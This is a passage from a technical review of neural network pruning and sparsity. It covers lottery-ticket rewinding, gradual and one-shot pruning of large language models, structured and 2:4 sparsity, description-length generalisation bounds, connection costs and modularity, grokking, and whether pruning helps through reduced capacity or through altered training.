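Gale and colleagues had found that the procedure failed on larger networks, and Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019) confirmed this for ResNet-50 in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*. Sparse networks trained from their original starting weights reached 73.7% accuracy, which was 2.4 percentage points below the dense network and barely above the 73.1% reached by networks with random connections.

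Rewinding the weights to an early point in training, instead of to the start, solved the problem. For ResNet-50, this point came about 5.5% of the way through training. For ResNet-20, a smaller classifier, it came after 500 of 63,000 steps. *Stabilizing the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2019) reports that some deeper networks, when pruned and rewound, were more accurate than the dense originals.

Frankle and colleagues studied what changes in those early steps. They trained two copies of a sparse network on the same data in different random orders, then measured the error as they gradually blended one copy's weights into the other's. If the error stays low throughout, the two copies have reached the same region of good solutions. At high sparsity, only the networks that passed this test matched the dense network. This is a correlation across a handful of image classifiers, but it fits the idea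 that early training determines which solution a network will reach, and that a sparse network has difficulty reaching one by itself.

Finding lottery tickets takes a lot of computation. Pruning a network to 3.6% of its weights by removing a fifth of the remaining weights at a time requires about 15 full training runs. The experiments separate the effect of the pattern of connections from the effect of the values on them. If sparsity favours general features, the pattern alone does not produce them in larger networks.

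### When to prune

Some methods choose which connections to keep before any training. They could save the most computation, but untrained weights contain no information about the task, and the rewinding results suggest that even brief training first would help. *One-shot* pruning, used by SparseGPT and Wanda, removes all the unwanted weights from a trained model at once. *Gradual* pruning alternates between removing some weights and training those that remain.

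ETAPS, the method in *Prune Gradually, Adapt Sparsely*, illustrates the gradual approach. With 32 stages and a final sparsity of 90%, the sparsity after stage i is

0.9 × (1 − (1 − i/32)³)

The first stage removes about 8% of the weights, and by stage 16 about 79% have been removed. Later stages remove far fewer weights and are followed by more training, from 8 steps after the first stage to 248 after the last. Only a small, changing subset of the weights trains at any time, which saves memory.

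ETAPS chooses weights by multiplying each weight's size by its average absolute gradient on small batches of text. Le Cun and colleagues could ignore the gradient because they assumed that training had reached a minimum, but a model that has just lost many weights is not at a minimum. Even at a minimum, the gradients on single batches need not be zero, because only their average has to be.

On LLaMA-2-7B at 90% sparsity, ETAPS reached a perplexity of 20.98, compared with 5.47 for the dense model. One-shot pruning with Wanda followed by training all the remaining weights on the same amount of text reached 31.27. Pruning with SparseGPT and then applying a recovery method that can also move connections gave 30.67. The methods differ in more than when they remove weights, but ETAPS also did better than a version of itself that removed them all at once.

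### Single weights, 2:4 patterns and whole units

A rule must also specify which weights it can remove. *Unstructured* pruning can remove any weight, but the scattered zeros it leaves give little speedup on ordinary hardware. *Structured* pruning removes whole neurons, attention heads or layers, leaving a smaller dense network that runs faster without specialised hardware. The *2:4* pattern is a compromise that allows at most two nonzero weights in each group of four neighbouring weights. Recent GPUs can multiply matrices with this pattern up to twice as fast as dense ones.

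Suppose one group of four weights is 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, and the next is 0.1, 0.05, 0.02 and 0.01. Removing half the weights by unstructured magnitude pruning would remove the entire second group, and the squares of the removed weights would add up to 0.013. A 2:4 rule has to remove the two smallest weights from each group, including 0.7 and 0.6, so the squares add up to about 0.85. Unstructured and structured pruning both limit the number of connections, and structured pruning usually limits the number of neurons too.

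Choosing whole units is also harder, because their outputs can cancel. *RAZOR* (2026) gives an example for mixture-of-experts models. If three experts produce 8, 3 and 10 and the model averages them, removing the first changes the average least. If the third produces −10 instead, removing the second changes the average least, even though the outputs have the same magnitudes as before. Removing experts can still save a lot of memory. In *Router Sensitivity Under Lightweight Fine-Tuning Identifies Prunable Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Models*, Janati, El Maghraoui and colleagues (2026) removed half of the experts and cut memory use by 49%. Their best version had 28.8% accuracy on a demanding test of knowledge, compared with about 16% when experts were removed at random.

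Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Small LLMs*, compared the kinds of pruning. They trained an 8-billion-weight model on 200 billion tokens, removed about half its weights by various methods, and trained each pruned model on 50 billion more. For comparison, they trained networks of the same shapes from random weights on all 250 billion tokens. The table gives average accuracy on eight tasks.

| Pruning method | Pruned, then retrained | Trained from random weights |
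|---|---|---|
| Single weights (Wanda) | 68.1% | 67.2% |
| Single weights (SparseGPT) | 67.5% | 66.3% |
| 2:4 (Wanda) | 66.7% | 66.2% |
| 2:4 (SparseGPT) | 66.7% | 67.1% |
| Narrower layers (FLAP) | 66.5% | 65.1% |
| Narrower layers (Minitron) | 66.3% | 67.5% |
| Fewer layers (Minitron) | 64.4% | 66.2% |

Accuracy after pruning falls as the removed pieces get larger, though after this much retraining the best and worst results differ by less than four points. Xu and colleagues conclude that pruning beats training from random weights only when it removes single weights or small groups. Two results don't fit this conclusion, since FLAP removes whole units and still beats training from random weights, while SparseGPT with the 2:4 pattern does not. With only 50 billion tokens, however, pruning did better than training from random weights in every case.

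### What current methods achieve

Until recently, methods that prune language models one layer at a time broke down beyond about 50–60% sparsity. *ROSE* (2026) changes the order in which SparseGPT prunes weights, but such refinement helps little at these levels. At 80% sparsity on LLaMA3-8B, it lowers perplexity from 203 to 172, which is still far too high for a usable model.

Lee, Jang and colleagues (2025), in *The Unseen Frontier*, blame the local error. Small errors in each layer add up, and requiring every layer to reproduce its old output rules out sparse models that would reach good predictions in another way. Their method, ELSA, uses the loss of the whole model. It keeps one copy of the weights that trains on text and a second copy that has to be sparse, and it pulls the two together until they agree. *Prune Gradually, Adapt Sparsely* compares ELSA and ETAPS with the older rules on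 LLaMA-2-7B, using perplexity and average accuracy on seven tasks:

| Method | Perplexity at 70% sparsity | Accuracy at 70% | Perplexity at 90% sparsity | Accuracy at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magnitude | 50,000 | 33.6% | 48,000 | 32.8% |
| Wanda | 77.1 | 35.3% | 6,477 | 32.6% |
| SparseGPT | 27.8 | 41.7% | 1,369 | 32.2% |
| ELSA | 12.4 | 46.7% | 28.0 | 38.4% |
| ETAPS | 11.0 | 49.2% | 21.0 | 38.8% |

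The dense model has a perplexity of 5.5 and an accuracy of 60.2%. Using the whole model's loss therefore prevents the collapse in perplexity but not a large drop in accuracy. Models with perplexities in the thousands score about 33% on these tasks, so at 90% sparsity ETAPS keeps only about a fifth of the dense model's advantage over them. ELSA and ETAPS also train on far more text than the one-shot rules use, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the choice of loss.

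Losses at moderate sparsity are larger for newer models and on harder tests. In *SpenseGPT*, Lee, Hwang and Rajbhandari (2026) pruned only the MLP layers of Qwen3-32B, without retraining, and averaged its scores on competition mathematics, science questions, instruction following and programming. In *Is 2:4 Sparsity Still Worth It?*, Qin (2026) applied the 2:4 pattern to Llama-3.1-8B, stored at 8-bit precision, and tested it on school mathematics problems. *Improving the Chain-of-Thought Compressibility of Pruned Reasoning Models via Long--Short Contrastive Pruning* (2026) reports how removing neurons that hold a quarter of Qwen3-8B's weights affects its performance on competition mathematics.

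| Model | Pruning | Retraining | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 50% of MLP weights, Wanda | None | 71.7 | 19.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 50% of MLP weights, SparseGPT | None | 71.7 | 60.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 25% of MLP weights, SpenseGPT+ | None | 71.7 | 70.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2:4, SparseGPT | None | 55.2 | 2.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2:4, SparseGPT | 1 billion tokens | 55.2 | 30.8 |
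| Llama-3.1-8B | 2:4, Sparse-Llama | 13 billion tokens | 55.2 | 63.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | Neurons, 25% of all weights | None | 61.4 | 2.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | Neurons, 25% of all weights | Training on the dense model's outputs | 61.4 | 41.7 |

Wanda and SparseGPT scored nearly the same on the 2023 tasks, but they are more than 40 points apart in tests on Qwen3-32B. Much of this gap is probably due to SparseGPT's correction of the remaining weights, since the Qwen3-32B tests require long chains of reasoning in which small errors can accumulate. SpenseGPT+ applies the 2:4 pattern to half of each MLP layer, leaves the more important half dense, and loses about one point.

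Qin's results also cast doubt on perplexity as a measure of recovery. The Llama models retrained on 1 billion and 13 billion tokens have almost the same perplexity (8.25 and 8.19), but the first solves half as many problems. Their retraining text also differed, so the amount of training may not be the only cause. The dense model's perplexity is 6.36, so even the model that fully regained its mathematics score predicts ordinary text less well than it did before pruning.

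## The case that fewer connections produce more general features

Sparse training and pruning are both meant to keep the connections that do most to lower the loss. Sharing a feature among several outputs saves connections, so a limit on connections should favour features with many uses. There is also a statistical argument that a network with few connections has a short description, which limits how far it can overfit.

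### The argument from reuse

Suppose that ten outputs all depend on the same concept, which a neuron can compute from 20 inputs. If each output has its own detector for the concept, the ten detectors need 200 input connections. If the outputs share one detector, it needs only 30 connections, 20 for input and 10 for output. Training a dense network does not penalise connections, so it could produce either arrangement. Under a tight limit on connections, sharing frees at least 170 of them for other uses.

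An L0 penalty favours removing a feature when its connections add more to the penalty than the feature takes off the loss. Suppose the shared detector, with 30 connections, lowers the loss by 0.01 for each of its 10 outputs, or 0.1 in total, while another detector, with 20 inputs and one output, lowers it by 0.03. At 0.002 per connection, the penalty is 0.06 for the shared detector, which is less than its reduction in loss, and 0.042 for the other, which is more. Rare features are also likely to be removed, because training averages the loss over all examples. A feature that lowers the loss by 1 on one example in 1,000 lowers the average by only 0.001. A tight limit on connections should therefore keep widely used features and drop rare ones, which would somewhat reduce accuracy on unusual inputs.

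By this argument, sharing a detector between outputs requires the fewest connections, but training may not find that arrangement. Most of the methods described so far judge weights one at a time. Removing one input from a separate detector eliminates only one connection and makes the detector worse. The number of connections falls substantially only when an output switches completely to the shared detector. Evci and colleagues found that sparse networks easily get stuck in poor solutions, so such switches may be rare.

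### Description length and the Occam bound

Suppose a network has a million weights, of which 10,000 are nonzero. At 8 bits each, the nonzero values take 80,000 bits to store. A full description must also record their positions, which takes about 80,800 bits because there are about 2 to the power of 80,800 ways to choose 10,000 positions out of a million. The total is about 161,000 bits, compared with 8 million for a dense network of the same shape.

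The *Occam bound* connects the length of a description to performance on new data. With probability at least 1 − δ, every network satisfies

error on new data ≤ error on training data + √((L ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / (2m))

where L is the length of the network's description in bits, m is the number of training examples and δ is a small chance of failure. The proof has three steps:

1. Take a single network, chosen before anyone sees the data. The chance that its error on m random examples is lower than its true error by more than ε is at most exp(−2mε²).
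2. Choose a code for describing networks, also before seeing the data, and allow each network a chance of failure of δ × 2^(−L). If no description is the beginning of another, these chances add up to at most δ over all networks.
3. Set exp(−2mε²) equal to δ × 2^(−L) and solve for ε, which gives the square root above.

The guarantee covers all networks at once, so it covers whichever one training produces. Few networks have short descriptions, so it is unlikely that one of them would fit the training data by luck.

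With a million training examples and δ = 0.05, the gap for the sparse network is at most about 0.24. If the network misclassifies 10% of the training examples, it should misclassify at most 34% of new ones. For the dense network, the formula gives a gap of 1.67. No error rate can exceed 1, so this bound is *vacuous*, meaning it guarantees nothing better than guessing.

In *Towards Learning Convolutions from Scratch* (2020), Neyshabur proved a version of this bound for methods that search for a sparse network inside a larger one. It depends mainly on the number of nonzero weights and only logarithmically on the size of the larger network. In the example above, choosing the 10,000 weights from 100 million instead of one million would lengthen the description to about 227,000 bits but raise the gap only to 0.28.

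### Bounds for real networks

Zhou, Veitch and colleagues (2018), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale*, applied this reasoning to pruned image classifiers. They removed all but 1.5% of the 431,000 weights of LeNet-5, a classifier of handwritten digits, and stored each remaining weight as a 4-bit code. They also tightened the bound by using the fact that small random changes to the weights hardly affect the predictions. *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization* (2022) improved on their results by letting training vary only a small number of combinations of weights. For language models, Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, used *quantisation*, which stores every weight with fewer bits without removing any.

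| Network | Task | Compression | Bound on error | Error when guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5 | Digits | 98.5% of weights pruned | 46% | 90% |
| LeNet-5 | Digits | Few combinations of weights | 11.55% | 90% |
| MobileNet | ImageNet | 67% of weights pruned | 96.5% | 99.9% |
| MobileViT | ImageNet | Few combinations of weights | 94.1% | 99.9% |
| LLaMA2-7B | Next token | 2 bits per weight | 47.5% | 99.99% |
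| LLaMA2-70B | Next token | 2 bits per weight | 58.3% | 99.99% |

These bounds are below the error rate of random guessing but often far above the true error. The pruned MobileNet, for example, misclassified about 40% of new images. Only Zhou and colleagues' bounds come from removing connections, and other kinds of compression have since produced better bounds.

The larger LLaMA model predicts text better than the smaller one but has a worse bound. With 1.2 trillion tokens of data and 2 bits per weight, the formula above adds about 6 percentage points to the bound for 7 billion weights and about 20 for 70 billion. Lotfi and colleagues' bound also covers only new continuations of contexts in the data, not new contexts. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2023) used an earlier method whose bounds improved with model size, but the compressed models wrote ungrammatical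 text.

*Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model without listing its weights. A student model generates many candidate pieces of training text, and a stronger teacher model selects the ones the student trains on. The code records only the teacher's selections. Anyone with the student's starting weights and random seed can use this code to repeat the training and recover the model. For models with billions of weights, this method gives tighter bounds than 4-bit quantisation would even if quantisation caused no errors. At the same loss, larger models had much shorter codes than smaller ones.

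This result weakens the link between sparsity and description length. A network with few nonzero weights must have a short description, but so can a network with billions of them. Qiu and colleagues give the example of a very large model trained on a few data points. Its weights are typically not sparse, but its description must be short because the starting weights and the data points determine everything else. The Occam bound therefore supports simplicity in general, and sparsity is one way to achieve it.

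Other recent bounds rely even less on counting a model's weights. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) and *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) describe only what further training adds to an existing model. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) counts concepts instead. If P concepts from a list of m are enough to reproduce a model's predictions closely, the description-length term is at most P ln(em/P), where e is about 2.718. For 1,000 concepts out of 100,000 and a million examples, this term contributes a gap of only about 0.05, though the full bound adds terms for the imperfect reproduction. This bound comes closest to the claim that fewer features mean better generalisation, and it can apply to a model with dense weights.

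Zhou and colleagues also tested whether memorised details take up more weights than general patterns. They trained 56-layer ResNets on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, after replacing different proportions of the labels with random ones, which a network can only memorise. Every network fitted its training data perfectly, and pruning half the weights did almost no damage to any of them. At higher sparsity, the networks with more random labels lost training accuracy sooner. Lotfi and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they reduced the precision of the weights in GPT-2 models, which forgot random sequences of numbers much faster than sequences generated by short formulas. Limiting the number or precision of weights thus does seem to favour regular patterns over memorised details, although pruning half of the ResNets' weights barely affected either.

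### Connection costs and modularity

The reuse argument predicts that penalising connections changes what the parts of a network do. Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013), in *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, tested this by simulating evolution. Each network received eight pixels and had to decide whether the left and right halves each contained an "object", one of a set of patterns. A population of 1,000 networks mutated and reproduced for 25,000 generations. In 50 runs selection favoured accuracy alone, and in another 50 it also penalised connections.

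Clune and colleagues measured modularity by how many more connections lay within groups of neurons than chance would predict. They then switched the task from deciding whether both halves of the input contained an object to deciding whether either did, or the reverse, and counted the generations that accurate networks needed to adapt.

| Measure (medians, except the share of runs) | Accuracy alone | Accuracy and connection cost |
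|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 98% | 100% |
| Modularity | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Share of runs that separated left and right inputs | 0% | 56% |
| Generations to adapt from "both" to "either" | 65 | 3 |
| Generations to adapt from "either" to "both" | 222.5 | 12 |

The networks that evolved with a connection cost often had one neuron that detected objects on the left and another that detected them on the right. When the task changed, such a network could keep both detectors and change only how it combined them. Detectors that can be reused across tasks in this way are close to what people usually mean by general features.

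The main experiments used the squared length of the connections as the cost, but counting connections gave similar results. Networks did not become modular when mutations removed connections ten times as often as they added them, so selection against connection costs mattered. Mengistu, Huizinga and colleagues (2015), in *The evolutionary origins of hierarchy*, found that connection costs also led networks to arrange modules in a hierarchy, and that hierarchy sped up adaptation even after controlling for modularity.

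These networks had at most 14 neurons between input and output, and they evolved by mutation rather than gradient descent. The researchers also chose a problem with two separable halves. A connection cost still increased modularity, though by less, on a problem that required information from all eight pixels at once. Modularity therefore does not always reflect real parts in the task.

### Local filters in image classifiers

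Experiments on image classifiers use gradient descent and much larger networks. In a convolutional network, the standard design for images, each neuron in an early layer reads only a small patch of pixels, and the network applies the same weights at every position. In a fully connected network, every neuron in the first layer reads every pixel. Neyshabur tested whether a fully connected network would learn to read local patches if training favoured few connections. His method, β-lasso, adds an L1 penalty and sets any weight below a threshold to zero at each step. All the networks in the table are shallow and trained on CIFAR-10.

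| Network | Training | Accuracy on new images |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | Ordinary | 78.63% |
| Fully connected | L1 penalty, no threshold | 82.45% |
| Fully connected | L1 penalty and threshold | 85.19% |
| Local patches by design | Ordinary | 85.86% |
| Convolutional | Ordinary | 87.05% |

β-lasso closed most of the gap to the network with local patches. Its first-layer neurons came to read small neighbourhoods of pixels, although nothing in the method indicates which pixels are next to each other. Shuffling the pixels of every image in the same way would not change its accuracy. However, the L1 penalty without the threshold produced more than half of the improvement, so smaller weights may explain part of it.

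Pruning can have a similar effect. In *Sifting out the features by pruning*, Pellegrini and Biroli (2021) trained a fully connected network on ImageNet photographs reduced to 32 by 32 pixels. They pruned it by the lottery-ticket procedure with rewinding, removing 30% of the remaining weights each round. Accuracy over 1,000 classes rose from less than 9% to more than 12% after 99% of the weights had been removed. The most connected neurons in the first layer took input from small areas of the image and responded to edges or patches of colour. Similar detectors appeared in different parts of the image.

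Pellegrini and Biroli then reduced the number of training images. The benefit of pruning shrank, and in the smallest sets both the benefit and the local patches disappeared. Both also disappeared when the 1,000 classes were sorted into ten arbitrary groups, which the network could learn mainly by memorising, but not when the groups were meaningful, such as dogs and devices. Pellegrini and Biroli suggest that pruning exposes structure already present in the trained weights. With too little data, random variation in the weights hides this structure. If pruning instead helped by reducing the capacity to memorise, it should have helped most when data were scarce or the groups were arbitrary.

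*How Iterative Magnitude Pruning Discovers Local Receptive Fields* (Redman, Wang and colleagues, 2024) provides more direct evidence that sparsity alone does not produce local detectors. At the same sparsity, removing weights at random left neurons with inputs spread much more widely across the image than removing the smallest weights did. Pruning also produced no local detectors in a network trained on artificial images that had the same average brightness and the same correlations between pairs of pixels as the real ones, but no sharp edges. Training on real images evidently gives larger weights to connections that help detect edges, and magnitude pruning then keeps them.

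### Sparse subnetworks and delayed generalisation

Some networks memorise their training data and start to generalise only much later, which researchers call *grokking*. Merrill, Tsilivis and Shukla (2023), in *A Tale of Two Circuits*, explain this as a competition between a dense part of the network, which dominates early, and a sparse part that generalises. They trained a network with 1,000 neurons on 1,000 strings of 40 numbers, each 1 or −1. The right answer was always the product of the numbers in the same three positions, which the network had to discover.

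The network soon answered every training example correctly but did no better than guessing on new ones. Later, its accuracy on new examples jumped to 100%. To see how many neurons the network was using, the researchers removed those with the smallest input weights until its predictions changed. After the jump, six neurons were enough to reproduce its predictions in three of the five runs, and eight in the other two, far fewer than before the jump. The weights of these neurons had grown rapidly while those of the others shrank.

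Merrill and colleagues suggest that the eight-neuron networks use one neuron for each of the eight possible combinations of the three relevant numbers. They also constructed a solution with six neurons. A solution with four exists, but training never produced it, so the networks became sparse without becoming as small as possible. This sparsity is in neurons, and it arose under an ordinary L2 penalty, without any limit on connections.

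The sparse part could cause generalisation or merely accompany it. In *Bridging Lottery Ticket and Grokking* (2023), Minegishi, Iwasawa and Matsuo tested this on addition modulo 67, where sums start again from zero after 66. They trained a network until it generalised, then made a lottery ticket from it, removing 60% of the weights by default. When trained, the ticket generalised almost as soon as it had learned its training examples. Connection patterns taken from networks before they generalised worked less well.

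Equally sparse networks from other pruning methods did not generalise sooner, and neither did dense networks with equally small weights. The pattern of connections therefore mattered more than their number. Minegishi and colleagues found that, at least in this task, removing the right connections without changing any remaining weight was enough to make a network that had memorised its training data generalise.

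### Objections to the argument

An upper bound on error does not show what causes the error. The dense network in the earlier example has a vacuous bound, but it might still do as well on new data as the sparse one. Shortening a network's description may also raise its training error by more than it narrows the gap between training and test error. In *Pruning's Effect on Generalization Through the Lens of Training and Regularization*, Jin, Carbin and colleagues (2022) retrained the image classifier VGG-16 in the same cycles that pruning uses, but without removing any weights. It did as well on new images as the pruned versions that kept more than 1% of their weights, so over that range, removing connections did not explain the improvement in accuracy.

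Removing connections can directly improve generalisation under some conditions. Yang, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Pruning Before Training May Improve Generalization, Provably*, analysed a two-layer network whose connections are randomly pruned before training. In their data, a single input value carries the signal for each class, while noise affects many values. With half the connections removed, about half the neurons still receive the full signal for their class, and each neuron receives only about half as much noise variance. The bound on the network's loss on new data therefore improves as more connections are removed.

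If too many connections are removed, however, too few neurons still receive the signal. The network then fits its training data by memorising noise and does no better than guessing on new data. The benefit also depends on the signal being concentrated in certain inputs, because if it were spread evenly, removing connections would weaken signal and noise alike.

Another objection is that a neuron with few inputs may be more specific rather than more abstract. A feature can be general because many outputs use it or because it responds to a wide range of inputs. An edge detector in Pellegrini and Biroli's network is general only in the first sense, because edges help to recognise many kinds of object but each detector responds to one kind of edge in one place. If Merrill and colleagues are right about the eight-neuron networks, each neuron there is also very specific, and the network generalises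 because its neurons ignore the 37 irrelevant numbers.

An abstract concept often has to combine many pieces of evidence. A limit on the total number of connections allows this, because a few neurons can keep many inputs. In Pellegrini and Biroli's network, some neurons kept many inputs, and removing those neurons did the most damage. A limit on the inputs to each neuron is stricter. If each neuron could take at most five inputs, the 20-input concept in the first illustration would need four neurons and a fifth to combine their outputs, and this would work only if the concept could be built from four such parts.

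The reuse argument also depends on connections being the scarce resource. Suppose two unrelated concepts each need 20 inputs and serve 10 outputs. They take 60 connections in total whether they use separate neurons or share one, unless they have inputs or outputs in common. A limit on connections therefore gives little reason to combine them, and combining them makes each interfere with the other.

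A limit on the number of neurons favours using the same neuron for several unrelated features, because sharing reduces the number needed. The superposition hypothesis predicts this sharing when neurons are scarce. Removing whole neurons could therefore leave coarser ones that serve many outputs without representing anything those outputs have in common.

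## The case that pruning helps by changing training, not size

Pruned networks are often slightly more accurate on new data than the dense networks they come from. The traditional explanation is that a smaller network has less *capacity* (ability to fit arbitrary data), so it overfits less. Hassibi and Stork warned in the 1990s that networks would overfit unless researchers removed weights. Han and colleagues, who applied pruning to deep networks in 2015, believed it improved accuracy by "finding the right capacity of the network". *Pruning as Regularization* (2025) still treats the pruning of speech recognition models as a limit on capacity.

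The idea that pruning helps by making networks smaller is hard to reconcile with the success of very large networks. Once a network can fit its training data almost perfectly, making it larger often lowers its error on new data. Removing weights from such a network should therefore raise that error, yet moderate pruning often lowers it. Besides shrinking the network, pruning disrupts it during training and usually comes with a lot of extra training.

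### Pruning as noise

Bartoldson, Morcos and colleagues (2019), in *The Generalization-Stability Tradeoff In Neural Network Pruning*, studied the disruption. They define the *instability* of a pruning step as the share of test accuracy that the network loses immediately afterwards:

instability = (accuracy before − accuracy after) / accuracy before

If a step cuts accuracy from 80% to 60%, its instability is 0.25 and its stability is 0.75.

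One study trained two image classifiers, VGG11 and ResNet-18, on CIFAR-10 and removed filters in steps during training. (A filter is a convolutional network's counterpart of a neuron.) All versions of a network lost the same number of weights, 42% for VGG11 and 46% for ResNet-18, but they differed in whether the smallest or largest filters were removed and in how many were removed at once. Versions with less stable pruning tended to have higher final test accuracy. The correlation between stability and accuracy was −0.73 for VGG11 and −0.43 for ResNet-18. The number of weights cannot explain these differences, since it was the same for all versions of a network.

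Bartoldson and colleagues also tried removing 59% of ResNet-18's weights:

| Filters removed | Stability (46% removed) | Accuracy (46% removed) | Stability (59% removed) | Accuracy (59% removed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest, in small steps | 99.96% | 87.65% | 99.94% | 87.52% |
| Smallest, in large steps | 99.47% | 87.72% | 98.91% | 87.95% |
| Largest, in large steps | 98.90% | 88.03% | 98.14% | 87.48% |

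In both cases, accuracy was highest when average stability was about 98.9%, and it fell with more disruption. Removing the largest filters worked best at 46%, although it destroys the most of what the network has learned. All the differences are small, about half a percentage point or less.

Bartoldson and colleagues compare pruning to dropout and similar methods, which set random units or weights to zero for one training step so that the others learn to work without them. Pruning sets chosen weights to zero permanently. If pruning helps by disrupting training, the benefit should not depend on keeping those weights at zero.

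To test this, the researchers temporarily set the largest filters of VGG11 to zero, then let them train again. Keeping the filters at zero for 50 training steps, about an eighth of a pass through the data, led to nearly the same final accuracy as removing them permanently. Accuracy dropped markedly when the researchers removed the returning filters at the end, so the network had put them back to use. Adding random noise to the filters for 1,105 steps, instead of setting them to zero, also raised accuracy substantially. This is their strongest evidence against the capacity explanation, because the final networks had all their weights.

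The researchers suggest that noise helps by leading training to *flat* solutions, where small changes to the weights barely raise the loss. They measured flatness in VGG11 in several ways, including the curvature of the loss and how far they could move the weights in the steepest directions before the test loss rose by 0.1. By every measure, less stable pruning produced flatter solutions, and flatter solutions were more accurate. They did not vary flatness alone, so flatness may accompany better generalisation without causing it.

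The main experiments used neither an L2 penalty nor randomly cropped and flipped training images, two standard ways to improve generalisation. When Bartoldson and colleagues added both, pruned networks were on average no better than unpruned ones. A gentler pruning schedule raised ResNet-18's accuracy only from 94.35% to 94.41%. On CIFAR-100, the best pruned network reached 73.41%, compared with 73.28% without pruning, and removing more than about 15% of the weights soon lowered accuracy. The noise from pruning seems to add little when a network already has other regularisation.

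### Longer training and wrong labels

Jin and colleagues examined the extra training that comes with pruning in rounds. In the method they studied, each round removes the smallest fifth of the remaining weights, resets the learning rate to its value early in training, and trains the network again. Reducing a network to less than 1% of its weights takes 21 rounds, so a classifier that normally trains for 160 passes through the data trains for about 3,300.

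Like VGG-16, three ResNets, including ResNet-50 on ImageNet, improved as much from longer training alone as from pruning. The exception was LeNet, a small digit classifier, which reached an error of 1.5% with one version of pruning and 1.8% with longer training alone.

Jin and colleagues compared the loss on each training example in the dense and pruned networks to find out what pruning changes. They grouped the examples by how far the network's predictions were from the correct label early in training. Examples with a large error at that stage tend to change the weights a lot, and so affect predictions for other examples too.

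At the sparsity with the best accuracy on new data, the pruned networks fitted every group of training examples at least as well as the dense networks. The improvement in fit was 3.5 to 71 times as large for the most influential fifth of the examples as for the rest. If pruning helped by limiting a network's capacity to fit data, the pruned networks should have fitted their training data worse.

At higher sparsity, the capacity explanation fits the results better. With 0.92% of its weights remaining, VGG-16 fitted its training data worse than the dense network but was still more accurate on new images. Jin and colleagues found that the examples highly pruned networks fitted worst were mostly unusual images, some of them mislabelled, such as a handwritten 5 labelled as a 3.

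They then randomly mislabelled some of the training images. The table shows VGG-16's error on new images, whose labels they did not change. The narrower networks have fewer neurons in each layer and trained for the normal time.

| Network | Original labels | 15% wrong | 30% wrong | 60% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 6.6% | 17.5% | 31.5% | 62.7% |
| Dense, longer training | 6.0% | 16.0% | 28.2% | 59.5% |
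| Narrower dense | 6.7% | 14.3% | 17.4% | 26.8% |
| Pruned | 5.9% | 12.5% | 15.5% | 25.3% |

With the original labels, longer training accounts for nearly all of the improvement from pruning, and a narrower network brings none. With many wrong labels, most of the improvement comes from the smaller size. When 60% of the labels are wrong, the narrower network achieves about 36 of the 37 percentage points that pruning gains, while longer training achieves about 3.

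The training losses show why pruning helped. With 15% wrong labels, the dense VGG-16 memorised the errors, typically giving a wrong label a probability of about 94%. The pruned network typically gave wrong labels about 4%, but still gave correct labels about 73%. Jin and colleagues then discarded the training images that the pruned network misclassified and trained a dense network on the rest. At 60% wrong labels, its error was 17.8%, lower than the pruned network's. A dense network can thus generalise well from such data if something else filters out the errors.

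Jin and colleagues conclude that the change in training and the reduction in size are both needed to explain why pruning helps. The reduction in size matters mainly when the training data contain many errors, which fits Zhou and colleagues' finding that pruning erases memorised random labels first.

One of their comparisons suggests that longer training may not explain all of the improvement, even with the original labels. After every round, this version of pruning resets the surviving weights to their values from early in training, so the final network has had only the normal amount of training, and the earlier rounds affect only which connections it has. VGG-16 still reached an error of 6.2%, compared with 6.6% for the dense network, so more than half of the improvement remained. But for the two ResNets trained on CIFAR images, this version was about as accurate as the dense network or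 slightly worse.

### Retraining pruned networks from random weights

Liu, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Rethinking the Value of Network Pruning*, separated a pruned network's structure from its history by keeping the structure, replacing the weights with random ones and training the network in the ordinary way. The new network was the same size as the pruned one but had inherited none of its weights and had not been disrupted by pruning. The table gives some of their results for accuracy on new images. "Normal" means as many passes through the data as the dense network had, and "longer" means more passes, since each takes less computation in a smaller network.

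| Network and data | Removed | Dense | Pruned | Random weights, normal | Random weights, longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-11, ImageNet | 50% of filters | 70.84% | 68.62% | 70.00% | 71.18% |
| VGG-19, CIFAR-100 | 50% of weights | 71.70% | 71.85% | 73.12% | 73.77% |
| PreResNet-110, CIFAR-100 | 50% of weights | 76.96% | 76.60% | 75.45% | 76.42% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 60% of weights | 76.15% | 76.09% | 73.69% | 74.91% |

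When pruning had removed whole filters, networks trained from random weights almost always matched or beat the pruned ones, so the weights inherited from the large network were of little use. Training from random weights mostly fell short on ImageNet when pruning had removed individual weights. The shortfall may reflect the difficulty of training with a fixed sparse pattern, which Evci and colleagues later investigated, rather than a lack of capacity.

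The VGG-19 result favours an explanation based on structure. That network had half its convolutional weights missing from the start, trained for the normal time without disruption, and beat the dense network by 1.4 percentage points. But the other architectures showed little or no gain. The pattern of connections also came from a trained network, so it may contain information about the data. The improvement may therefore not come from having fewer weights.

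Experiments on lottery tickets have a similar limitation. They compare networks with the same number of connections, so they show that something other than size affects accuracy. In *Implicit Regularization and Generalization in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2026), networks with 10% of their weights came within 1.15 percentage points of the full network when they started from their original weights, and did 2.80 points worse when they started from new random ones. Liu and colleagues found that this advantage can depend on the learning rate. For VGG-16 with 80% of the weights removed, a low learning rate gave 92.75% accuracy from the original starting weights and 92.07% from random ones. The usual, higher rate gave 93.74% and 93.72%.

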